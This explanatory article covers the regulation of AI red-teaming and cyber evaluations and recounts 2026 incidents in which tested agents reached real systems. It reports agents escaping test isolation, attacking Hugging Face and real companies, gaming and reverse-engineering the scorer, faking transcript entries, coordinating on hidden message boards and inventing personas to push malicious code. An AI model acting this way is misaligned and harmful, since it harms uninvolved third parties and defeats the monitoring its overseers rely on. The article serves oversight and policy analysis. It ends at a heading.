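# Regulation and independent oversight of AI red-teaming and security evaluations

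## What AI security evaluations are and who checks them

An AI security evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do in an attack on computer systems, or of how well the model's safeguards withstand attack. The best-known method is red-teaming, in which people or software play the attacker to find failures. It comes from ordinary cybersecurity, where teams of professionals test systems in the same way. Developers (the companies that train the models) run these tests on their own products. Outside evaluators, which may be companies, non-profits or government institutes, also run them, mostly because a developer has agreed to let them.

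The subject drew little public attention until July 2026, when an OpenAI evaluation ended in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Since then, legislators, courts and researchers have argued over who should be able to require and supervise these tests and how the law applies when a test reaches someone else's computer.

### What evaluators test

The word "testing" covers three rather different jobs.

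One type of security evaluation measures a model's ability to attack computer systems. Evaluators build a target, tell the model to break into it, and record how far it gets. The model usually works as an agent, meaning it plans and carries out many steps by itself, using software tools.

Another is testing safeguards, the measures meant to stop people from misusing a capable model. These are the training that makes the model refuse and the filters, which developers call classifiers, that block dangerous requests. Testers attack the model using methods such as overwhelming it with complicated material, giving a harmless reason for a harmful request, or injecting malicious code, according to an explainer from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Specialists at the UK government's AI Security Institute do this work with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute's *How we're working with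 frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for it, which are to show governments where the risks are and to help the companies fix weaknesses.

Test results for a model's capabilities and for its safeguards mean little in isolation. A model that can take over a company's network is a modest concern if nobody outside the laboratory can get it to try, but a serious one if an amateur can persuade it to in an afternoon. Weak safeguards matter much less on a model that can barely write a working script.

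The remaining job is the audit, which examines the developer rather than the model. An auditor checks whether a company has followed a legal standard or its own stated rules, often those in its frontier AI framework, a published document on how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. (A frontier model is one of the largest general-purpose models; several US laws and bills set the threshold at 10^26 training operations.) For example, the auditor checks whether the company ran the tests it promised before release and acted on the results. The audits required by US state law are of this type. An audit result doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, since a company can pass because its rules were weak or fail because its staff skipped a step.

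The terms for these evaluations are not settled. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying as closely related activities, and much policy writing uses the words interchangeably. This causes problems in legislation, because a statute that requires an "audit" may not require anyone to attack the model.

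### Flags and ranges

The simplest test of a model's ability to attack systems is the capture-the-flag exercise, which human hackers have long used in competitions. The evaluator hides a short piece of text, the flag, inside a deliberately flawed system, and the model has to find the flaw, exploit it and report the text. In an easy exercise, the system might be a website whose login form passes whatever a visitor types straight to its database. A model that spots this can type a database command in place of a password, get in, and read the flag from the administrator's page. Scoring is easy because the evaluator only has to check whether the model reported the right text.

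Scores on these exercises have risen fast. No model could complete the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

But each flag tests one skill in isolation, while a real attack on a company chains dozens of steps across many machines. Evaluators therefore use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for the model to work through. In the flawed-website example, the login form would be only the way in. The model would then have to find a password that an employee had left in a file, use it to enter a second machine, and continue until it controlled the whole network. The institute's range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and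 the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

These numbers can overstate or understate a model's ability. The ranges are easier to attack than real networks because they have no active defenders, lack defensive tools that companies often run, and don't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it access to the network. However, a low score may reflect a low limit on how many tokens (fragments of text) the model could process. The institute allowed each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the range, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

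A model's failure on a test is also a poor guide to its abilities. Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-network portion, so the result was weak evidence of its skill with industrial machinery. In later tests by the AI Security Institute, a newer version of the same model solved "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10, so any rule based on the earlier result would have needed rewriting.

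### Why evaluators switch the safeguards off

When a model refuses to attack a target, testers don't learn whether it could have succeeded. Any ability it has remains available to anyone who later finds a way past the refusal, steals the model, or downloads an openly published one and strips out its protections. Evaluators who want to know a model's full ability therefore ask for a version with its safeguards lowered. Developers frequently supply such versions to CAISI, the US government's testing centre, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

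The UK institute does the same. In some tests it has also left the internet connection open, because a capable human attacker would have one and the agent may need to download tools.

The evaluator has taken a model that may be good at breaking into computers, removed the filters that would stop it, and ordered it to break in. The remaining protections for everyone else are the test environment (the computers and network in which the evaluation runs) and whatever restraint the model learned in training. If the environment has a gap or a deliberate opening, the agent can reach third-party systems, whose owners never agreed to take part.

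In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's security team found that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of anything. In its *Incident Report*, the institute called open access and disabled classifiers common practice in frontier evaluations. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models, and it conceded that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved. The institute is one of the most experienced evaluators in the field, which suggests that less practised testers have the same problem.

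### Who does the testing

Developers do much of this testing themselves. They know the model best, have complete access to it and can fix what they find. But Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told a workshop in October 2024 that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) records her remark, along with an account by Lama Ahmad of OpenAI, who said the company recruits external red-teamers to look for new risks, turns to specialist bodies such as government institutes for particular subjects, and supports independent research on evaluation methods.

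A contractor offers an outside view and often has skills the developer lacks, but it works for the developer and may want another contract. An independent non-profit has less reason to please the developer, though it still needs the developer's cooperation to get access to an unreleased model. Non-profits can also check governments. METR, one such non-profit, is to review the UK institute's July incident. Government institutes can draw on knowledge that private testers cannot have. The US agreements, for example, allow for tests in classified settings and for evaluators from across the government.

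Some researchers test AI models without being invited. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, had extracted personal information in training data from models and had worked out how to steal parts of a commercial model. He told the same workshop that conventional software testing has settled rules on whom to tell about a flaw and when, while his own procedure with AI models amounted to writing a paper and putting it online. Other speakers complained that AI auditors have no protection against retaliation, and many at the workshop wanted a safe harbour, a promise in law or contract not to punish testers who keep to stated conditions.

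The table shows the usual arrangement for each kind of tester. Individual contracts differ.

| Tester | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who grants access | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, if it wishes |
| Paid contractor | Developer | Developer | Developer | Whoever the contract names, often the developer |
| Independent non-profit | Developer and non-profit, by agreement | Donors or grants; sometimes the developer | Developer | Non-profit, within the agreed terms |
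| Government institute | Developer and institute, by agreement | Taxpayers | Developer | Institute, if it wishes |
| Uninvited researcher | Researcher | Researcher, employer or grant | Nobody; the researcher uses what the public can use | Researcher, at their own legal risk |

The access column matters most, because an evaluator's financial independence and independent judgement count for little if the developer can refuse to hand over the model, or hand it over two days before release. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone can download them. The US centre has assessed one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, without needing to ask for access.

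### Two things a law can regulate

A legislature can require that models be tested, and it can separately regulate how testers run their tests. To require testing, it must decide which models are covered, who may test them, at what point before release, and who sees the results. Rules for testers can address how tightly they seal the test environment, who watches while the agent works, the scope (the list of systems and actions the test may involve), and what the tester owes to a stranger whose computer the agent enters. Hacking law already governs part of how tests are run, because it depends on authorisation, the permission of a system's owner to enter it.

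*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, names ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. It lists the lack of statutory powers to obtain models separately from the lack of controls on how developers contain models internally before release.

Filling only the first gap could make matters worse, because a duty to test leads to more tests, run with safeguards off and in environments of uneven quality. The UK institute's remedies after July all concern how it runs its own tests, and they don't bind any other evaluator. It now plans to justify each grant of internet access instead of allowing it by default, to monitor evaluations live so that it can block an agent that strays, and to design every test on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions.

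### From the 2023 order to today's agreements

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 briefly created a federal duty in the United States to red-team some AI systems. The order defined red-teaming as an organised search for a system's weak points, often by dedicated teams using an attacker's methods. By IAPP's account, it required developers of powerful general-purpose models to red-team them to standards that NIST would write, and to submit the results to the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the government's voluntary agreements with developers continued. The US AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST, had announced the first of these, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the unit the Center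 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Carvao (2025) read as a move from safety towards "secure innovation". Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, by which time the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. A spokesperson confirmed then that the older partnerships were continuing under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

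The American centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it has no permanent head. One director lasted only days in April 2026, and the successor resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence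 and perhaps money. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right while the centre does not publish its research. Its formal brief is also mixed. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the centre is meant both to evaluate dangerous capabilities and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

A second American channel opened in June 2026, when an executive order set up a voluntary, classified assessment of models' cyber abilities. If a model crosses a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with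 nobody outside to catch errors. Chowdhury made much the same complaint about companies. The administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Britain's institute, which dates from November 2023, is larger and publishes more, but its legal basis is no stronger. It works with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in December 2025 the government also signed a memorandum with Google DeepMind that states a "shared intent" to collaborate (DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, 2025). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute cannot compel any company to share a model and say that its early access has been under threat. It has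 not lost that access altogether, as a minister confirmed in October 2026 that it was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). But the institute is not a regulator, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when the institute's assessment of a model differs from its own.

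## OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation and the Hugging Face intrusion

These arrangements became a public controversy because of a test that OpenAI ran by itself, on its own models and in its own test environment. In July 2026 the agents under test got past the environment's isolation, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users. Hugging Face found the intruders and shut them out on 13 July without knowing whose they were. OpenAI did not recognise them as its own until 20 July, although its staff had seen signs of trouble in May, June and early July.

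### What OpenAI was measuring

The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives the model existing software with a specified flaw, and the model has to build a working attack that uses the flaw to retrieve a flag. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. The intrusion involved both GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and a research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and work with other agents but never planned to release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the main outside review of the case, attributed about 95% of the attacking agents to the research model.

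ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw, which unintentionally makes many of the tasks impossible. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from that group. Agents working on impossible tasks had a very large reasoning budget and were trained to be reluctant to give up, so they had plenty of time to look for ways to cheat.

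OpenAI (2026) explained in its first public statement that it had followed the usual practice of switching off its classifiers and reducing the models' tendency to refuse. It also ran the models without the standing instructions that tell its commercial models to stay within bounds, and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they go ahead.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning and alerts a person would not have interfered with the measurement, because the model can continue until someone intervenes. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimated in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be slightly optimistic, because OpenAI had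 by then tuned its methods to the behaviour it was looking for.

This left a general cybersecurity tool monitoring the research network, and on-call staff to answer its alerts. In its technical report, OpenAI called the test "routine testing" and did not name anyone who approved it or its restart on 7 July. The company has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that this authority was unclear at the time.

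### The warnings and the timeline

In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June the monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a similar board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run "was not required". A week later the agents' traffic brought down an internal service, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, closed the gaps they knew about and let testing resume.

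OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But some of their colleagues had known about it for more than a week, and others since May. The company had the information it needed to stop but failed to get it to the people making the decision.

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, METR's review and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

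| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run posts the first known message asking other agents for help |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team notices |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run take administrator control of an internal OpenAI service |
| 27 June | The monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the run continue |
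| 4–6 July | The service fails; responders discover the compromise and rebuild it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement |
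| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to ask whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own network leads staff to start stopping the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence and make the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their findings |

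The alert that finally prompted OpenAI to act concerned a later attack on its own research network, not the Hugging Face intrusion. Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later, and in that time the agents gained control of more of the network. OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face the next day, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and it contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

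### How large it was and how long it lasted

METR's president, Chris Painter, said in Senate testimony that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). METR wrote in its review that there were "tens of thousands" across several models. The two figures may cover different batches of runs. In both the testimony and the review, METR reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

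The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

Hugging Face first reported more than 17,000 recorded events and later counted about 17,600 attacker actions, not all of them on its own systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates about 4,900 of the actions to 9 and 10 July, before the agents had run anything on Hugging Face's servers. Two-thirds fell on 11 and 12 July, a Saturday and Sunday, which fits Hugging Face's first description of an intruder moving through its systems "over a weekend".

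Other published durations range from two and a half days to six, mostly because they are counted from different starting points. The figure of two and a half days comes from Hugging Face's account, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, and covers the agents' time inside the company's infrastructure, from early on 11 July to the afternoon of 13 July. The full set of recovered actions starts on 9 July and spans four and a half days, which is probably the source of the "four days" on the open internet in an opinion article from the Office of Rep. Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). The "six-day period" in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) matches the calendar days from 8 to 13 July, when the main message board was active. A better measure of OpenAI's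 oversight is the 12 days between the agents regaining internet access on 8 July and OpenAI realising what they had done.

### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI itself hired the security company CrowdStrike for the outside review, to assist OpenAI's lawyers and check OpenAI's account of what the models had done in its own and Hugging Face's networks. The technical report doesn't separate CrowdStrike's conclusions from OpenAI's, so outsiders cannot tell whether CrowdStrike disagreed with anything.

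The review of the agents' behaviour was more open. On 29 July OpenAI agreed on seven questions with METR and the research organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI proposed one of them, about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher then spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

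The reviewers began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them more, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning. They also received the contents of the main message board and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the research model, to which OpenAI had restricted access, or search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report, but METR stated that it had marked in the text every removal that was important to its conclusions.

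OpenAI initially said in July that models were trying to steal test solutions, but METR found a different motive. It found that many agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but expected the automated scorer to reject any flag they had not captured through the specified flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and received full marks. This means the evaluation could also have overstated what the models were able to do.

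METR also found that agents had faked some entries in at least 96 transcripts, recording one command while running another. The fakes it caught were small trials, and where agents gave a reason, they said they were trying to deceive the scorer rather than people. Still, any evaluator that relies on such transcripts now has to consider whether the model under test has altered them.

The reviewers acknowledged weaknesses in their work. Three people had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, which was too many to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. Other copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the reviewers. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators in had influenced some of its editing decisions, but it stood by its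 conclusions.

The agreement's exclusions matter more for regulation. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned fixes, and it did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. Only OpenAI has explained why its staff let the testing continue. A fuller inquiry would need much deeper access. METR has asked for investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, according to the technology news site The Decoder. It would also like experiments that remove parts of the data to see which parts produced the behaviour.

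### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It also announced these changes:

- High-risk tests run in more isolated environments, behind two separate layers of network controls and with no direct internet access.
- Monitors read the models' reasoning in every training run and evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
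- The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
- A revised incident plan sets out which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams respond, and who can stop or restart a run.
- OpenAI uses its own models to attack its research environments regularly and look for gaps.
- Training rewards models for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is broken, and teaches them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.
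- Checks for misbehaviour extend to models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The 30-minute rule addresses the failures of June and July most directly, because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. Other parts of the plan were unfinished in August, including a tool to halt a whole class of evaluations at once. OpenAI's internal safety group and a board committee have reviewed the plan, but it names no outside body to check that the company carries it out, and OpenAI can change it at any time.

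### The response in Congress

Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" and a separate bill for independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The following week, in remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Maria Cantwell cited the intrusion to argue for a strong federal testing system. In August, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported.

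Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation with a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) dates the letter to 9 September. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hawley asked 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, and called it reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behaviour. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he also accused OpenAI of withholding important details and complained that the outside reviewers had "limited visibility" into the circumstances of the attack and its aftermath. METR's own description of its scope supports his complaint about visibility.

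Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information needed to assess its models. OpenAI answered both senators by pointing to its investigation and published report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, a day after a non-profit sued OpenAI over the intrusion. Altman declined an invitation to testify. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development and stronger monitoring during training, testing and use. A duty to test before release would not have covered the research model, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

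Hobbhahn also wanted developers to preserve people's ability to read models' reasoning, which both METR's review and OpenAI's new monitors depend on. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people could not follow, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months". Researchers had seen partly unreadable reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before, and he knew of no reliable technical fix.

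The senators were divided over China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, warned that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, worried about a competitive disadvantage. Gallego doubted that a government that controls its internet so tightly would let AI agents operate unchecked. The objection from Ernst and Peters applies mainly to slowing development, and much less to requiring someone to watch a hacking test while it runs.

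### Rogue AI or human error

The popular reading in Congress was that the AI had gone rogue, and there is good evidence for it. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions limited them to the specified flaw. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then carried on. A few declined to take part. On this reading, the law should deal mainly with the model, by having evaluators test both its hacking ability and its behavior when a task goes badly, and by letting officials shut it down. The article from Lieu's office calls for a kill switch.

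Other accounts focused more on the staff. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) criticised gaps in monitoring and governance. One of OpenAI's own experiments supports this focus, because it showed that the way people set up the test greatly affected the models' behaviour. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software setup of its commercial ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

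If human error was the main cause, the law should deal with how developers run tests. It could require live monitoring and a named person with the power to stop a run, and make developers report near misses such as the one on 5 July. It could also let outsiders inspect the test environment before a dangerous test begins. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also focuses on institutions, urging the government to examine "systemic failures" with regulation in mind.

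Treating the incident as human error is the better guide to regulation here. A kill switch would have done little in July, because OpenAI could already stop the runs and for 11 days did not know that it needed to. Federal officials with their own switch would have known even less. But careful staff would not have been enough either. OpenAI had tested its isolation beforehand, and the agents defeated it using flaws that the software's maker did not know about. A rule that only required developers to follow good practice as they understood it in June might well have allowed this test. A containment standard therefore has to assume that the model will look for a way out and may find one that nobody has thought of.

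## Tests by Anthropic, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own test records for similar cases. By 4 August, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had announced that agents in other evaluations had acted against real systems. In each of these evaluations, an outside evaluator had built or run the test environment, which already had a working internet connection.

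### Anthropic's models in Irregular's environment

Irregular, a contractor, builds hacking exercises for several leading AI developers and runs their unreleased models through them. In each of the exercises that went wrong for Anthropic, the model was meant to target a fictional organisation on a simulated network and find a flag there. Anthropic told its models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but didn't tell them where they could look for the flag. The machines were in fact online, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

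In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model's reasoning shows that it came to recognise the company as real in all four runs, but it carried on. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

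Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package was meant for the fictional company, but 15 real systems installed it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials leaked from that system to enter the company's database. To open a PyPI account, the model had first searched for an email address and a phone number, and had even looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. A human tester who had done all that would very likely have realized that the exercise was not isolated from real systems.

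When an internal research model couldn't reach its own target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the system was real. Anthropic found this somewhat reassuring in July, but when it later reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most reruns.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found all three cases among 141,006 runs. On 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations. It could reach only two at first, and neither had noticed anything.

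The oldest of these intrusions dated from April, so it had gone undetected for about three months. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office objected that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the intrusions. Anthropic's account of its earlier monitoring supports the objection, because for most evaluations it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

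The July search also missed a January intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, when it was gathering transcripts for METR and came across some that the search had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed the intrusion on 9 September, after the company had widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. By then, Anthropic had notified everyone affected and signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four cases, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

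### One contractor, several customers

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during one of Irregular's exercises. Like Anthropic's models, they had been told that they had no internet access. OpenAI (2026) reported that a model had used a basic security flaw to attack a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, and had then found and used credentials for the site. It added that Irregular had described related incidents at other laboratories "from the same testing environment".

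The Anthropic and Irregular cases are largely the same. All of Anthropic's incidents took place in exercises that Irregular had built, and the matching name was involved in incidents with both Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's model. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures by the company's customers to a single scenario and denies that they are materially separate incidents. That account fits the incidents involving the matching name but not all of Anthropic's, since Anthropic stated that each of its three July cases involved a different scenario.

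The scenario with the matching name tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular usually checks that its invented names don't belong to anyone, but this domain was obscure and the check missed it. According to Irregular, the model's instructions included the target's internal addresses. Anthropic wrote that none of the prompts had stated which systems were in scope. Both accounts can be true, because instructions can include the target's addresses without saying that all others are forbidden.

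Irregular also explained why nobody noticed the intrusions. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring tools help little because almost everything a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack, and customers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours. This is a fair account of why the logs were hard to read, but someone could have found the underlying fault without them by checking, before the first run, whether the machines could reach the internet.

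Irregular disabled the exercise and made sure the affected parties knew. It waited to publish its own account until its customers had published theirs, and wrote that it did so out of respect for their disclosure processes.

### The UK institute's open connection

The British case differs because the internet connection was deliberate. The test was meant to cover three connected simulated networks with a flag at the end. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems that they could not, but it did not cover what they could do online.

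Between 25 and 28 July, the AI Security Institute ran its exercises 122 times with seven models. It later counted 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The institute cautioned that most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

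That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. The agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

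GPT-5.6 Sol picked up one such leftover, a credential that another developer's agent had exposed online. Its other out-of-scope action was to make a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, though there is no sign that anyone's system connected to it. The institute had put each agent on its own virtual machine, but the open connection let agents from competing companies influence one another.

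The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, because a person was alert. It also found that in some runs, its own error in the prompt had made the exercise appear impossible to solve within the rules. This is only a partial explanation, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

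On the morning of 28 July, about three days after the activity began, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff ended every run within an hour. This was much faster than Anthropic or OpenAI had managed, but partly by luck, because an agent that had used only ordinary connections might have gone on for longer.

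Later that day the institute briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity authority, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August. Before publishing its report, it also notified GitHub, where most of the activity took place, and worked with GitHub to alert the users the agents had approached.

| | Anthropic's models at Irregular | OpenAI's models at Irregular | UK institute |
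|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Accidental | Accidental | Deliberate |
| What the models were told about the internet | That they had no access | That they had no access | Nothing about permitted use |
| Limits on targets | Implied | Implied | Explicit for the simulated networks, implied for the internet |
| Means of detection | Later review of transcripts | Later investigation by Irregular | Security monitoring |
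| Time to detection | About three months for the April case, seven for the January case | OpenAI and Irregular gave no date | About three days |

### What independence does not provide

An evaluator's independence matters when it reports its results, but it does not affect whether the test environment leaks. The UK institute is a public body with no stake in Anthropic's or OpenAI's sales, but it left the connection open and had nobody watching the runs live.

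Bringing in an outsider can add risks. Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular set up the machines, but neither made sure that the prompt was true. A contractor that serves several developers can also repeat the same mistake with all of them, as happened with the matching name. When Anthropic reviewed its defences in August, it concluded that a company-wide security effort begun in April had overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all".

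Outsiders helped uncover the failures, but only after third parties' systems had been entered. Irregular warned OpenAI two days after Anthropic had contacted it, and the January intrusion came to light because METR needed transcripts. A legislature that wants independent testers will have to ask how they contain their tests as well as whether they have conflicts of interest.

### Bad instructions or bad judgement

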